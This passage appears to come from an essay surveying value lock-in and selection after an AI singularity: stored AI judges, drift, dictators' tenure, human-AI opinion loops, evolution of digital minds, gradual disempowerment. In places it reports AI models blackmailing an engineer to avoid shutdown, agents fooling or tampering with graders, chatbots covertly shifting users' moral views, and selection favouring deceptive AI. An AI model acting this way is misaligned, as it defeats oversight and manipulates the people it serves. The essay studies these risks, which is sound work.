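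Most of these results come from changing a model's weights through training. They are strong evidence against letting enforcers learn freely, but weaker evidence against using a judge with fixed weights that reads about one case and then returns to its original state. A misleading argument could still sway such a judge, but the effect would not carry over to the next case. The problem is greatest for systems that need years of learning to do their work, such as those that work as researchers or engineers.

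Testing after every update may not be enough for those systems either. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) cites work by Bakman and colleagues, who argue that testing only a model's answers cannot guarantee that it will stay aligned after another update. The proposal therefore depends more on tools that can read a model's internal computations. The work on personas is encouraging because it identified an internal feature that controls the misaligned behaviour.

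Training can also improve a model's values. In tests in 2025, models from several companies sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) returns to this problem at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reports that the company's solution was to teach the model the reasons for good behaviour as well as the rules. A stored judge would have to handle new cases, and reasons might also carry over to those better than rules do. But Anthropic (2026) still found serious failures in the summer of 2026, when it looked for such behaviour in simulations with leading models from six companies.

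### What is feasible in principle and what is feasible now

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say there is a "solid" case that values could be stored and that a dominant institution could protect itself from disruption. They are less sure that AI systems would carry out the stored values faithfully. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to.

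They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve it by giving up growth and new technology altogether. Lasting for billions or trillions of years would require space travel, and would carry the risk of meeting aliens and of physical events that nobody can predict from a few centuries of science. Leaving aliens aside, they think a stable society could more likely than not last a trillion years, and they give its feasibility a probability of at least 20%. These are personal judgements, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 mainly concerns the part they already considered least certain.

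Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that the builders of such an institution have ample resources and plenty of time, so their argument doesn't require that anyone could build it soon after AGI arrives. Under those conditions, they think the relatively easy version of alignment that lock-in needs is probably solvable. They also think stability might come without much deliberate effort in a technologically mature world where people no longer died of old age and alignment took few resources.

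Engineers could largely build the storage part of the scheme now, but not the other parts. They can copy a model's weights exactly, keep them in many places and start the same model again years later. Nobody knows how to give a model chosen values with enough confidence to make it a permanent judge, or how to check that it will keep those values while it learns. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that automated researchers had made progress in reducing measurable alignment failures, but it had not tested whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

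Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if people widely build powerful AI before solving these problems, misaligned AI systems will probably end up controlling the world. Those systems could use the same copies, codes and resets to preserve goals that no human chose.

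## Why values change between generations and whether that would stop

Empires, religions and moral codes have kept changing or disappearing throughout recorded history, so preserving values for millions of years would be unprecedented. Many people therefore doubt that anything we do now could still matter in the distant future. If they are right, it makes little lasting difference whose values prevail during a singularity.

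### The wash-out objection

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models this objection with a constant yearly risk. Suppose that a government bans a cruel practice that would otherwise have stayed legal. Two kinds of event could later cancel the effect of its decision: a new regime might lift the ban, or, had there been no ban, reformers might have won one anyway. After either event, the law no longer depends on what the first government did. If such events occur at a rate of r per year, the chance that the decision still matters after t years is

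e^(−rt).

If the decision stops mattering at a rate of 1% a year, it has an even chance of still mattering after 69 years, but only about a 1-in-22,000 chance after 1,000. At a rate of one in a million a year, it has a 37% chance of still mattering after a million years. Even if expansion into space makes the resources at stake grow with the cube of time, those resources multiplied by the chance that the decision still matters are proportional to t³e^(−rt), where r is the yearly rate. This peaks after 3/r years and then shrinks towards zero.

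Anyone who expects value lock-in must therefore claim that r will become extremely small. Tarsney keeps it constant, partly to test longtermism (the view that we should focus mainly on the far future) under unfavourable assumptions. He also points out that today's most worrying threats to human survival were mostly unimaginable a century ago, so new ones may replace those we overcome. Survival is his main example, but he means the model to cover institutions and moral values too.

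MacAskill replies in his essay for Forethought that r has been high for reasons that technology could remove. People die, they cannot choose the values of those who replace them, and inventions and rebellions upset their plans. Foreign conquest is another reason, and it could keep r high even if all the internal causes of change disappeared.

### Ageing and succession

The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Stalin had a programme to make himself immortal, and Caplan estimates an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if it had worked.

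Anders Sandberg, a researcher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disagrees. He gave his reasons in a podcast interview, *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Sandberg used databases of political leaders to estimate how age affects the risk of losing power, and then removed that effect. Without it, the average dictator stayed in power only four years longer, on top of about 12. The risk is high at first, falls as rulers eliminate their rivals, and later rises slowly, partly because of age. But few dictators die at home in bed, and most are removed by the people around them.

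As a rough estimate, if a dictator's risk of losing power were the same every year, an average of 12 years in power would mean a yearly risk of 1/12, and an average of 16 years without ageing would mean 1/16. Ageing would then account for a quarter of the total risk. Removing all the other risks but leaving ageing would extend the average to 48 years, and removing ageing as well would leave nothing to end the dictator's rule. Immortality alone would therefore extend most dictators' rule only a little, but it would greatly extend the rule of one who no longer had to fear his own subordinates.

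An average can also hide exceptions. If one dictator in 250 ruled for an extra thousand years and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would still be four years. No database could contain such a case, because nobody has ever ruled that long. Dictators also seem to be staying in power to greater ages. Jacob Nyrup of the University of Oslo finds that their average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. Longer lives could explain this, but so could better methods of holding on to power.

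Caplan and Sandberg are partly answering different questions. The Soviet state survived Stalin's death in 1953, but within three years his successor had denounced him. Sandberg's figure measures how long one person stays in office, which is weak evidence of how much a regime's ideology depends on that person.

Sandberg worries more about universities, where professors who never aged could become ever more skilled at academic intrigue and hold their posts indefinitely. He suggests term limits, perhaps a century in any one job. He considers the evidence mixed for the old saying, based on a remark by the physicist Max Planck, that science advances one funeral at a time. He also sees little sign that countries with older populations are more rigid, but such comparisons involve people who live to about 80 and may not apply to people who live to 300.

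### Children and designed successors

Even when rulers stay the same, a population's values change because children differ from their parents. Suppose 95% of children keep a belief their parents hold and nobody else adopts it. After 20 generations, or about 500 years, only 36% of the descendants would still hold it. If 99.99% of children kept the belief, it would take about 7,000 generations, or more than 170,000 years, for the share to fall by half.

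MacAskill thinks technology could let one generation pass its values on faithfully to the next. He expects most new minds to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks parents could probably gain similar control over the preferences of their biological children. A dictator who could design the population would not need to spy on it, since people would sincerely support the regime. Even without a dictator, if all parents chose the values that their community approved of, the moral views of one period would pass to everyone born afterwards. If moral progress depends partly on newcomers who never learned the old views, it might then stop.

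Parents who could design their children's values would choose the ones they want their children to have, which may differ from their own. A parent might regret a prejudice and not want to pass it on, or might want a child more ambitious than either parent. Values could change quickly for a generation or two before they settled. If parents kept choosing whatever values helped children get ahead, values might not settle at all, because competition would decide which ones spread.

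### Editing one's own beliefs

People who lived for thousands of years might still change their minds, unless they could fix their beliefs in place. We can now influence our own beliefs only clumsily, for example by choosing our friends or what we read. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to edit their beliefs directly, which would be easiest for digital people, whose beliefs are stored as code or numerical weights. A religious believer could make their faith immune to any evidence. A party member could prove their loyalty by making it permanent, and others might do the same under social pressure. Someone could also choose a preference that left them no motive to reverse it, such as a desire to obey a certain teacher and to keep that desire.

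Even if permanent edits were rare, they would accumulate. Suppose that each year one person in a thousand makes a belief permanent, and that nobody ever undoes such an edit. After 1,000 years, 63% of an undying population would have done so, and after 5,000 years more than 99%. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue similarly that a society with a fixed chance every year of entering a stable state will eventually end up in one. Tarsney's formula shows that a constant yearly risk eventually ends any state that people can leave. The same formula supports the other side of the dispute here, because it makes a state that people can enter but never leave almost inevitable.

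The argument fails if some people would never make such an edit, or if a society enforces a ban on these edits. It also assumes that an edit does only what its user intends. A person who edited one conviction might find that others had changed too, as happened to language models in the experiments on emergent misalignment.

### Inventions that favour new values

Inventions can also change values, as farming did, and as the printing press did by helping Protestantism spread. These changes would end once nothing important was left to invent, but a singularity would first make them much more intense. If a century of inventions arrived in ten years, the same people would have to absorb changes that once took four generations.

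Sudden wealth might also change values. According to research by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, people who grow up with scarcity put more weight on conformity and security, while those who grow up secure care more about autonomy and self-expression (cited in Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, 2026). A civilisation that became enormously rich might therefore go through one more large shift before its values settled.

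Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that inventions could lose much of this influence even before technological maturity. A new technology can bring people with different values to power only if the competitors are fairly evenly matched. Once a single coalition is dominant and has plenty of loyal AI, no invention is likely to help its opponents enough. Values would also restrict behaviour less. A warrior culture might once have lost out to merchants because its members despised trade, but with AI, such a culture could have systems that trade as well as anyone's.

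This argument covers only values that spread by making their holders stronger. Dominance does not protect people in power from inventions that can change what they believe, as printing did by exposing princes to new arguments.

### Rebellion

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman distinguish coups that a regime's own soldiers and officials carry out or allow from revolts that succeed even though those supporters stay loyal. Loyal AI enforcers would prevent the coups, and enough of them could also crush any revolt. Since most dictators in Sandberg's data fell to insiders, automating the army and the civil service would probably do more for a dictator's security than a cure for ageing. Automation would also remove a protection for everyone else, because human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

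The risk might rise before it fell. A half-automated regime would no longer need most of its officers but would depend heavily on the few engineers who could reprogram its machines, and a small group can plot more easily than a large one.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime could remove these causes of change gradually. It could reach "lock-in escape velocity" by using each period of secure power to secure another twice as long. The first step might not require grand ambition. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that fast AI could fit many wars and shifts of power into one human lifetime, so even leaders who only wanted to survive and stay in office would need unusually stable institutions. Once they had built these, further stability might take little extra effort, although it could also become harder to achieve. They could also wait until later to decide which values to preserve.

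If the first period lasts 10 years, 17 periods take about 1.3 million years. The table shows how the outcome depends on the chance of failure in each period, starting from 10%.

| Chance of failure per period | Chance of lasting all 17 periods | Yearly risk in the 17th period | If the periods continued for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 17% | 1 in 6 million | certain to fail |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | 70% | 1 in 110 million | certain to fail, but very slowly |
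| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 81% | 1 in 430 billion | 81% chance of lasting |

A regime can last indefinitely only if its chance of failure in each period shrinks fast enough that the sum of these chances stays finite. If the chance starts at 10% and halves each period, the sum is no more than 20%. This is demanding because each period is twice as long as the one before, so the yearly risk has to fall by three quarters each period. Even a constant 10% chance of failure per period requires the yearly risk to halve each time.

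Any fixed risk that the rulers cannot remove would break this pattern. If disasters beyond their control struck once in a million years on average, the chance of lasting all 17 periods would be at most 27%. The rulers would also have to overcome dangers they had never experienced. A regime that has lasted 10,000 years without failing can be fairly confident that its yearly risk has been below about 3 in 10,000, but it can't infer from its record that the risk is as low as one in a million. It would have to rely on theory and simulation to show that. Even a regime that kept power would preserve its values only if each set of rulers wanted the same things as the last.

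MacAskill suggests that the American founders may already have started such a process. Their liberal values have lasted 250 years in modified form, and might last far longer if the United States led the way to superintelligence and built those values into AI-enforced institutions. On the doubling schedule, however, 250 years is only partway through the fifth period.

### When people and AI learn from each other

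Values might also stop changing without anyone planning it. Language models learn from what people write, and people learn from the models. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) ask whether this loop could stop a whole population's opinions from changing.

In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. At each step, every person takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement. The AI combines everyone's estimates and announces the result, and people combine this with their own measurements. Their mistake is to treat the AI as an independent source, when it is partly repeating what they told it. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's confidence in their estimate, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. The group is certain to settle on a wrong answer if

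(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1,

and otherwise it converges on the truth. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The left-hand side is the factor by which borrowed confidence grows each time it passes from people to the AI and back. Above 1 it grows exponentially, while real measurements accumulate only at a steady rate, so later evidence can never make up for the early errors. But a large population would not automatically cross the threshold, because people may give less weight to a source that pools more opinions.

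Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, each starting with an opinion on a contested topic, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy acted as an expert, although its only information came from the other copies. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. But people differ far more than copies of one model do, and the simulated people received no new evidence from the world.

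Qiu and colleagues analysed about 840,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year, measuring the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. It also took a sudden downward turn at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as the hypothesis predicts if newer versions have learned from more recent users. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. Three dates is a small sample, something else may have changed at the same time, and what people ask a chatbot about is an imperfect guide to what they value. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

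*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) compared simulated groups of 25 AI agents with the same agents working alone. The groups lost more variety of opinion and ended up more extreme, so interaction adds to whatever uniformity the models already have. But opinions can converge without becoming extreme. In the simulations in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), an AI instructed to be neutral weakened echo chambers and drew people towards the middle.

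Groups that include humans may behave differently from AI-only groups. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a story-rewriting experiment in which AI-only groups lost variety, while mixed groups better balanced variety with creativity. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), a human group kept the widest range of opinions, while a mixed group ended up the least polarised and no longer held any negative opinions. But the researchers ran each of those two conditions only once.

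For the loop to hold people's values in place, conversations with AI would also need to have lasting effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, then discuss some of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. When the chatbot argued for stricter judgements, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and was 7.0 two weeks later. The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people repeat a test, which could partly explain the changes. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled this out.

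Ordinary use may have weaker effects. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking to language models shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns, but only temporarily. In *Search or Chat?* (2026), about two thirds of people who used a chatbot to learn about a debated topic did not change their attitude, and results were similar for people who used a search engine.

Personal assistants might slow change in another way, by reinforcing what each user already believes. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, model people whose values adjust to changing circumstances while an assistant pulls them back towards its picture of their past values. If circumstances change at a steady speed v, people's values end up behind by

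v (α + λ) / (λw),

where α is the assistant's influence, λ is how quickly it updates its picture of the user, and w is how quickly people adapt by themselves. With the paper's default values, values lag 40 time steps behind circumstances, compared with 20 without an assistant. An assistant that updated its picture completely at every step would reduce the lag to 22.

Tomašev and colleagues describe this as a risk of value lock-in, but a constant lag means that values keep changing as fast as circumstances do. They also simulated a sudden shock, after which people with very influential assistants seemed to be stuck, but the run ended 120 steps later. With the default parameters, the equations imply that the gap would halve about every 90 steps, compared with every 14 without an assistant. If circumstances stopped changing at technological maturity, everyone's values would eventually come to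 suit the final conditions, wherever they had started.

In Qiu and colleagues' model, early errors decide the outcome only while trust stays high enough. If people or developers reduced the trust weights until the product fell below 1, the borrowed confidence would fade and new measurements would gradually correct the answer. A new generation might not have the same effect, because its members would learn from the same AI.

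## How selection could continue after a singularity

Even if every individual kept the same values for ever, a population's values could change, because some individuals would multiply faster than others. Error-correcting codes and a cure for ageing would not prevent this. They might even promote it, since a mind that wanted many copies of itself would pass that desire on to them intact.

### What selection needs

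Selection takes place wherever individuals vary, their offspring or copies resemble them, and some of the differences affect how fast they multiply. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, starts from an equation by the geneticist George Price that shows how these conditions combine. Let z be any trait that a number can describe, such as the hours a day that a mind is willing to work. Let w be the growth of an individual's line divided by the average growth. Over one generation, the population's average z changes by

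Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

The first term is the covariance of growth and the trait, which is positive if hard workers multiply faster than others. It is zero if everyone works equally hard, or if hard work makes no difference to growth. The second term measures change through imperfect inheritance, since Δz is the difference between parent and offspring. Perfect copying makes the second term zero but doesn't change the first, so technology that stopped value drift would not weaken selection.

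The speed of selection depends on the difference in growth rates. If a type grows faster than the rest by s per unit of time, its numbers relative to theirs multiply by e^(st). To get from one in a million to half the population, that ratio has to rise a millionfold, which takes

t = ln(1,000,000)/s ≈ 13.8/s.

With an advantage of 1% a year, the type needs about 1,400 years. With an advantage of 100% a month, it needs about 14 months. (Both rates compound continuously. A type that merely doubled relative to the rest once a month would need 20 months.)

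Digital minds could meet all three conditions faster than living things do. A copy needs only hardware to run on, which is how OpenAI could set thousands of agents to work at once on the Navier–Stokes problem. Digital minds need not rely on random mutations for variation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that developers can retrain artificial agents efficiently and recombine their software almost at will, and that the agents can pass vast amounts of information to one another. A copy of a trained model also inherits everything the original learned, whereas children are not born with the skills their parents acquired. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls this kind of inheritance Lamarckian, after the naturalist who thought that animals pass on what they acquire in life, and examines how it changes the speed of adaptation.

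### Breeders and ecosystems

Selection does not have to produce selfish machines, because people can do the selecting. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that selection works as well in computers as in living things and reliably produces selfish and aggressive creatures. But he and his colleague Simon Friederich compare the evolution of AI so far to the domestication of animals. Farmers bred cattle for docility, and companies likewise keep the models that do what customers want.

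In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a similar line between "breeder" settings, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" settings, in which the open environment determines what spreads. Boudry thinks they overstate how close the dangerous kind of evolution is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answer that uncertainty about serious or irreversible harm is no reason to delay precautions. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators have no measurable threshold for when a system is evolvable enough to need controls. This argument is mostly about the near future. Over thousands of years, the breeders would have to keep control continuously while competing with one another.

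Human selection can also favor the wrong traits. In Harris's model, AI systems design their own successors and humans decide how much computing power each one gets. Average fitness need not rise, since a system might design successors worse than itself. But if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of exact copies, the population concentrates at the highest fitness that any line can reach. If deceiving the evaluators adds to the resources a system earns through real ability, the population ends up both capable and deceptive.

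Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgement, but AI agents can try to cheat on such tests. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation in which roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A breeder who rewarded the highest scores would have favoured those agents, although a single evaluation is not evidence of selection over generations.

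Lo and Zhao also ask when AI that helps people could survive competition with AI that helps only itself. Their answer depends on disasters, because copies of one model share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can hit them all. If people then restore the systems that have been useful to them, helpfulness works like insurance. Suppose selfish systems double every year for nine years, then lose 99.9% of their copies in the tenth. They end the decade with about half as many copies as they started with. Helpful systems that grow by only 80% a year, but are restored to half their pre-crash number, end with about 99 times as many as they started with.

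The insurance people provide by restoring AI systems loses its value once the systems can repair themselves, or once there are too many for people to restore. People may also stop making the effort to find out which systems deserve help, since everyone benefits from that work even if only some do it. Lo and Zhao find that even where selection preserves some helpfulness, it may preserve too little for humans to survive.

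### Why free copying would bring back subsistence incomes

Humans are a poor guide to how such a population would behave, because we do not try very hard to multiply. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, observes that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible should donate as much as he can to sperm banks, and few men do. Our ancestors evolved a desire for sex and an inclination to care for children, which were enough to produce large families before reliable contraception. Human nature is therefore out of evolutionary equilibrium with the modern world. If technology and society stopped changing, Bostrom would expect selection to restore the equilibrium, perhaps by giving people a direct desire for descendants or a strong dislike of birth control. Cultural change might restore it before genetic change does. He cites 1953 research on the Hutterites, a religious community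 that rejects contraception, whose women had nine children on average.

This disequilibrium is part of why people today are rich. Average income rises only if the economy grows faster than the population, and human populations grow slowly. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. Digital minds would face neither delay, and Bostrom thinks their numbers could double in days or less.

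Even a slower rate of copying would end prosperity. If the economy doubled every year and the number of digital minds doubled every month, income per mind would fall by nearly half each month. A population that started with a thousand times the income it needed would reach subsistence in 11 months. For a digital mind, subsistence means the cost of its electricity and hardware. A government that guaranteed every copy a minimum income would soon go bankrupt. Settling other stars would not prevent this, because exponential copying would soon require more resources than were within reach.

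Selection could continue even if only some people copied themselves. Bostrom assumes that at least some people alive today would make many copies of themselves if they could, and would give up leisure to do it. Preventing new variants would not stop these people, because they already exist. It would also be difficult, because new traits can arise without copying errors, through learning, enhancement or the combination of parts from different minds. A society might be able to prevent new traits only by banning experiment and reorganisation altogether.

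### Two scenarios of Bostrom's

Low incomes would push digital minds to give up anything that did not earn back its cost. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, they find it cheaper to buy arithmetic from a specialised program than to do it themselves. Later they buy language, and finally they hire executive programs to manage their affairs and make their decisions. Minds that keep these abilities have higher costs, and the minds that outsource gradually displace them. In the end, the economy consists of specialised parts that trade with one another, and it might have great wealth and technical skill but no conscious beings left to enjoy them.

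The most efficient unit could be about as complex as a human mind, because a mathematics module might work well only with a matching language module. Firms exist for a similar reason, since buying every task on the market would cost more than doing some of them in-house. Bostrom grants this possibility but sees no strong reason to count on it. Human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which cannot exchange modules or send huge amounts of data to one another. The scenario also requires that consciousness be unnecessary for efficient work, and nobody knows whether it is unnecessary.

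In his other scenario, everyone stays conscious but has nothing to enjoy. People value humour, friendship, games and art for their own sake. Our ancestors' enjoyment of such things helped them survive and reproduce, or at least did not hinder them much, but it may not help in future. The fittest minds might do monotonous work without a break to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

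Dancing and jokes could survive in a competitive world if they proved that someone had abilities worth trading for. Peacocks grow extravagant tails to show their health, since only a healthy peacock can support one, and people write poetry and throw parties partly for similar reasons. Bostrom has three doubts about this. First, much display in nature serves to attract mates, but digital minds may not reproduce sexually. Second, digital minds might have easier ways to prove their quality, such as letting an auditor inspect them, much as banks now judge applicants by their accounts rather than their watches. Third, some displays have no value in themselves, such as those at potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest, where Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying great quantities of their own property.

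Bostrom uses the two scenarios, neither of which he claims is likely, to undermine the belief that because evolution produced us, it tends to lead somewhere good. Any species able to look back on its past would find that evolution had led to intelligent observers, even if evolution had failed to do so on almost every other planet.

He also separates two meanings of "outcompeted". Minds that value leisure might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive indefinitely without declining in number while their share of a growing world shrank towards zero. Secure property rights could prevent extinction but not the loss of share, since faster growers would reach unclaimed resources first.

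### The farming precedent

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses the rise of farming as its main historical example of competition causing a change that almost nobody would have chosen. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support larger populations and tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. No band could have prevented the change by refusing to farm, because its neighbours would have taken its land.

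This is the model for what Assadi calls an evolutionary future. The term excludes futures in which somebody has chosen the competition and its purpose, as when a government makes firms compete because it wants cheaper goods. It also excludes a compromise that leaves every party a little dissatisfied, if the dominant powers would have accepted it at the start. An evolutionary future is not bad by definition, and people living today might even prefer it to the one their rulers would have picked.

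Assadi describes two possible results of continued competition. Competition might settle into a stable pattern that no single actor can leave without losing, as farming did until industry replaced it. Or it might change what the actors want. Digital minds could evolve to enjoy their work more, or to fear doing it badly, and lose interests that no longer helped them compete, as whales lost their feet. If their descendants later gained the power to stop competing, they would use it to preserve the values that competition had given them. Lock-in might then come too late to preserve anything humans care about.

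The farming case is strong evidence that competition can override what people want, but it comes from a world where no one could coordinate beyond a small region. Assadi accepts that later technology could change the outcome. A world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a large advantage for defenders could each prevent an evolutionary future.

### Selection when technology stands still

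Competition in the modern world seems to allow a good deal of choice. Many countries survive despite restricting nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks puts them at a disadvantage. He warns that this freedom may not last. If economic growth runs into physical limits, population growth could push income per person back towards subsistence, making the past few centuries a short break between two long periods of scarcity.

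His other reason is that if technology stopped changing, competition would have time to weed out inferior practices. So far, technology has changed too fast for competition to do this under any given set of conditions. People criticize generals for always fighting the last war, but this would not be a fault if the next war were going to be the same.

Selection could have much larger effects if technology stopped changing. By the formula for the speed of selection, a practice with an advantage of 1% a year would have spread from one in a million to only about 12 in a million in the 250 years or so since the Industrial Revolution, and by then some invention might have turned its advantage into a handicap. If technology stood still for a million years, a practice starting from the same share would reach half the population with an advantage of only about one part in 70,000 a year, which a group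 might gain by giving up a holiday, a scruple or a taste for opera.

A singularity might therefore weaken selection at first and strengthen it later. While a century's worth of inventions arrived every decade, few customs would stay advantageous long enough to spread, except among minds that copied themselves just as quickly. Once invention slowed, small differences in growth would have time to add up. Technological maturity removes one of the main causes of changing values, but it need not end evolution and could make selection more effective.

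A world where selection continues after a singularity could still stop changing. In a constant environment, selection can reach a point where no available variant does better than the prevailing one. Selection then preserves the prevailing variant, much as lock-in would. But change could also go on indefinitely if each strategy beats one rival and loses to another, as in rock, paper, scissors.

### Colonists selected for speed

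Space would provide both a fixed technology and a very long race. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models settlers who spread between "oases" such as stars. The first to arrive at an oasis owns it. A colony grows there for a while and then launches "seeds", which may be of any size, towards new oases. The average number of new colonies that each colony founds is

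G = R / (C × A),

where R is the amount of resources it has at launch, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must send for one to survive the journey.

Suppose a strategy gives G = 3. Settlers who follow it could launch earlier, with fewer resources, and still found more than one colony each. Anyone who had waited would find the best stars taken. This continues until G falls to 1. At the leading edge, each colony then grows as fast as it can and puts everything into its seeds, and on average one seed survives. Sturdier seeds are a great advantage because a colony can launch far fewer of them. If a trillion ordinary seeds are needed for one to get through, a million would be enough if they could travel twice as far before meeting the same danger, and a thousand if they could travel four times as far.

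*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) describes frontier colonists who have the most advanced technology possible but whose lives are about as hard as those of wild animals or subsistence farmers, because any colony that spent much on luxuries would have fallen behind. The argument requires colonists to vary in character, pass it on, and compete for enough generations. Hanson estimated at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now.

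While technology near Earth is still improving, a later, richer expedition can overtake colonists who break the rules. Once technology stops improving, nobody can catch a ship already travelling at the highest practical speed. A central power might therefore lose its ability to control the frontier just as technology reaches maturity.

Hanson's model predicts less about values than it first appears to, because most of the settled region would eventually lie far behind the frontier. He assumes that even a moderately developed colony can defend itself with few resources, and he finds that selection acts only weakly against leaving a few settlers behind. The fastest colonists would arrive first, but the settlers they left behind could fill the region according to their own more or less arbitrary preferences.

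### Gradual disempowerment

Competition could also take power away from humans on Earth. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People also steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but strikes and purchases only work while people have labour to withhold and money to spend.

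Competition could erode human control even if no AI system sought power. If AI did nearly everything better and more cheaply, a firm that insisted on close human supervision would lose ground to one that didn't. For example, if supervised firms started with half the market and grew 5% a year more slowly than the rest, they would have a tenth of it after 44 years. Firms that had replaced their workers would also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and a state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. People might continue to get richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, or AI-run industries might outbid them for land and energy until they struggled to meet basic needs.

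Tom Davidson, who worked on the estimates of an industrial explosion, disputes the economic step in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that people would lose their wages, but some would still own capital. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to human owners. If they did earn wages, easy copying would push those wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax whatever was left. Owners would also decide which culture to pay for. Top politicians and company heads could ask truthful AI advisers where events were leading, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people. If alignment is solved, he thinks everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than a small group seizing most of it or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

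He also gives the most convincing version of the argument he can. In it, some 20 leading AI companies compete, and their systems are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. Each person who relies on these systems gains an advantage over his neighbours, while humanity as a whole loses. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, such as indifference to anything more than 20 years away, and those who hold back are a shrinking minority. Here competition selects among ideologies, and advisers who tell the truth don't help because few people want to hear it.

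*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios on different grounds, arguing that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while human influence declines. A crisis or political backlash could interrupt this process. But the slower it is, the harder it may be to say when anyone should object.

Davidson's reply is a good answer to the claim that all humans would lose power, but it doesn't show that selection would stop, because owners of capital also differ in how much they reinvest. If capital earned 20% a year, the fortune of someone who reinvested everything would grow by 20% a year, while the fortune of someone who spent a quarter of the income would grow by 15%. After 300 years, the ratio of the first fortune to the second would be about 350,000 times what it was at the start. Humans might still own the world, but most of it would belong to people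 who had never wanted to spend their income.

### Whether patient values could keep up

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith addresses this problem in a 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, by separating work from the values that direct it. Parents can hire a guard for their children without being good at guarding themselves. Similarly, human values could shape the future even if human labour became worthless, provided that capable AI worked on people's behalf.

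Carlsmith credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with an argument that such values need not lose. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people can copy every move of a rival who wants to fill it with paperclips. Both gather resources as fast as possible and differ only at the end, when they decide what to build. In principle, waiting until then is only a tiny disadvantage. If carrying plans for a happy society slowed a ship by one part in a billion, the ship would be ten light years behind after travelling ten billion, which is trivial next to the size of a galaxy. The expansion of the universe also puts more distant galaxies out of reach, so the race would eventually end and patient settlers could start to enjoy what they had.

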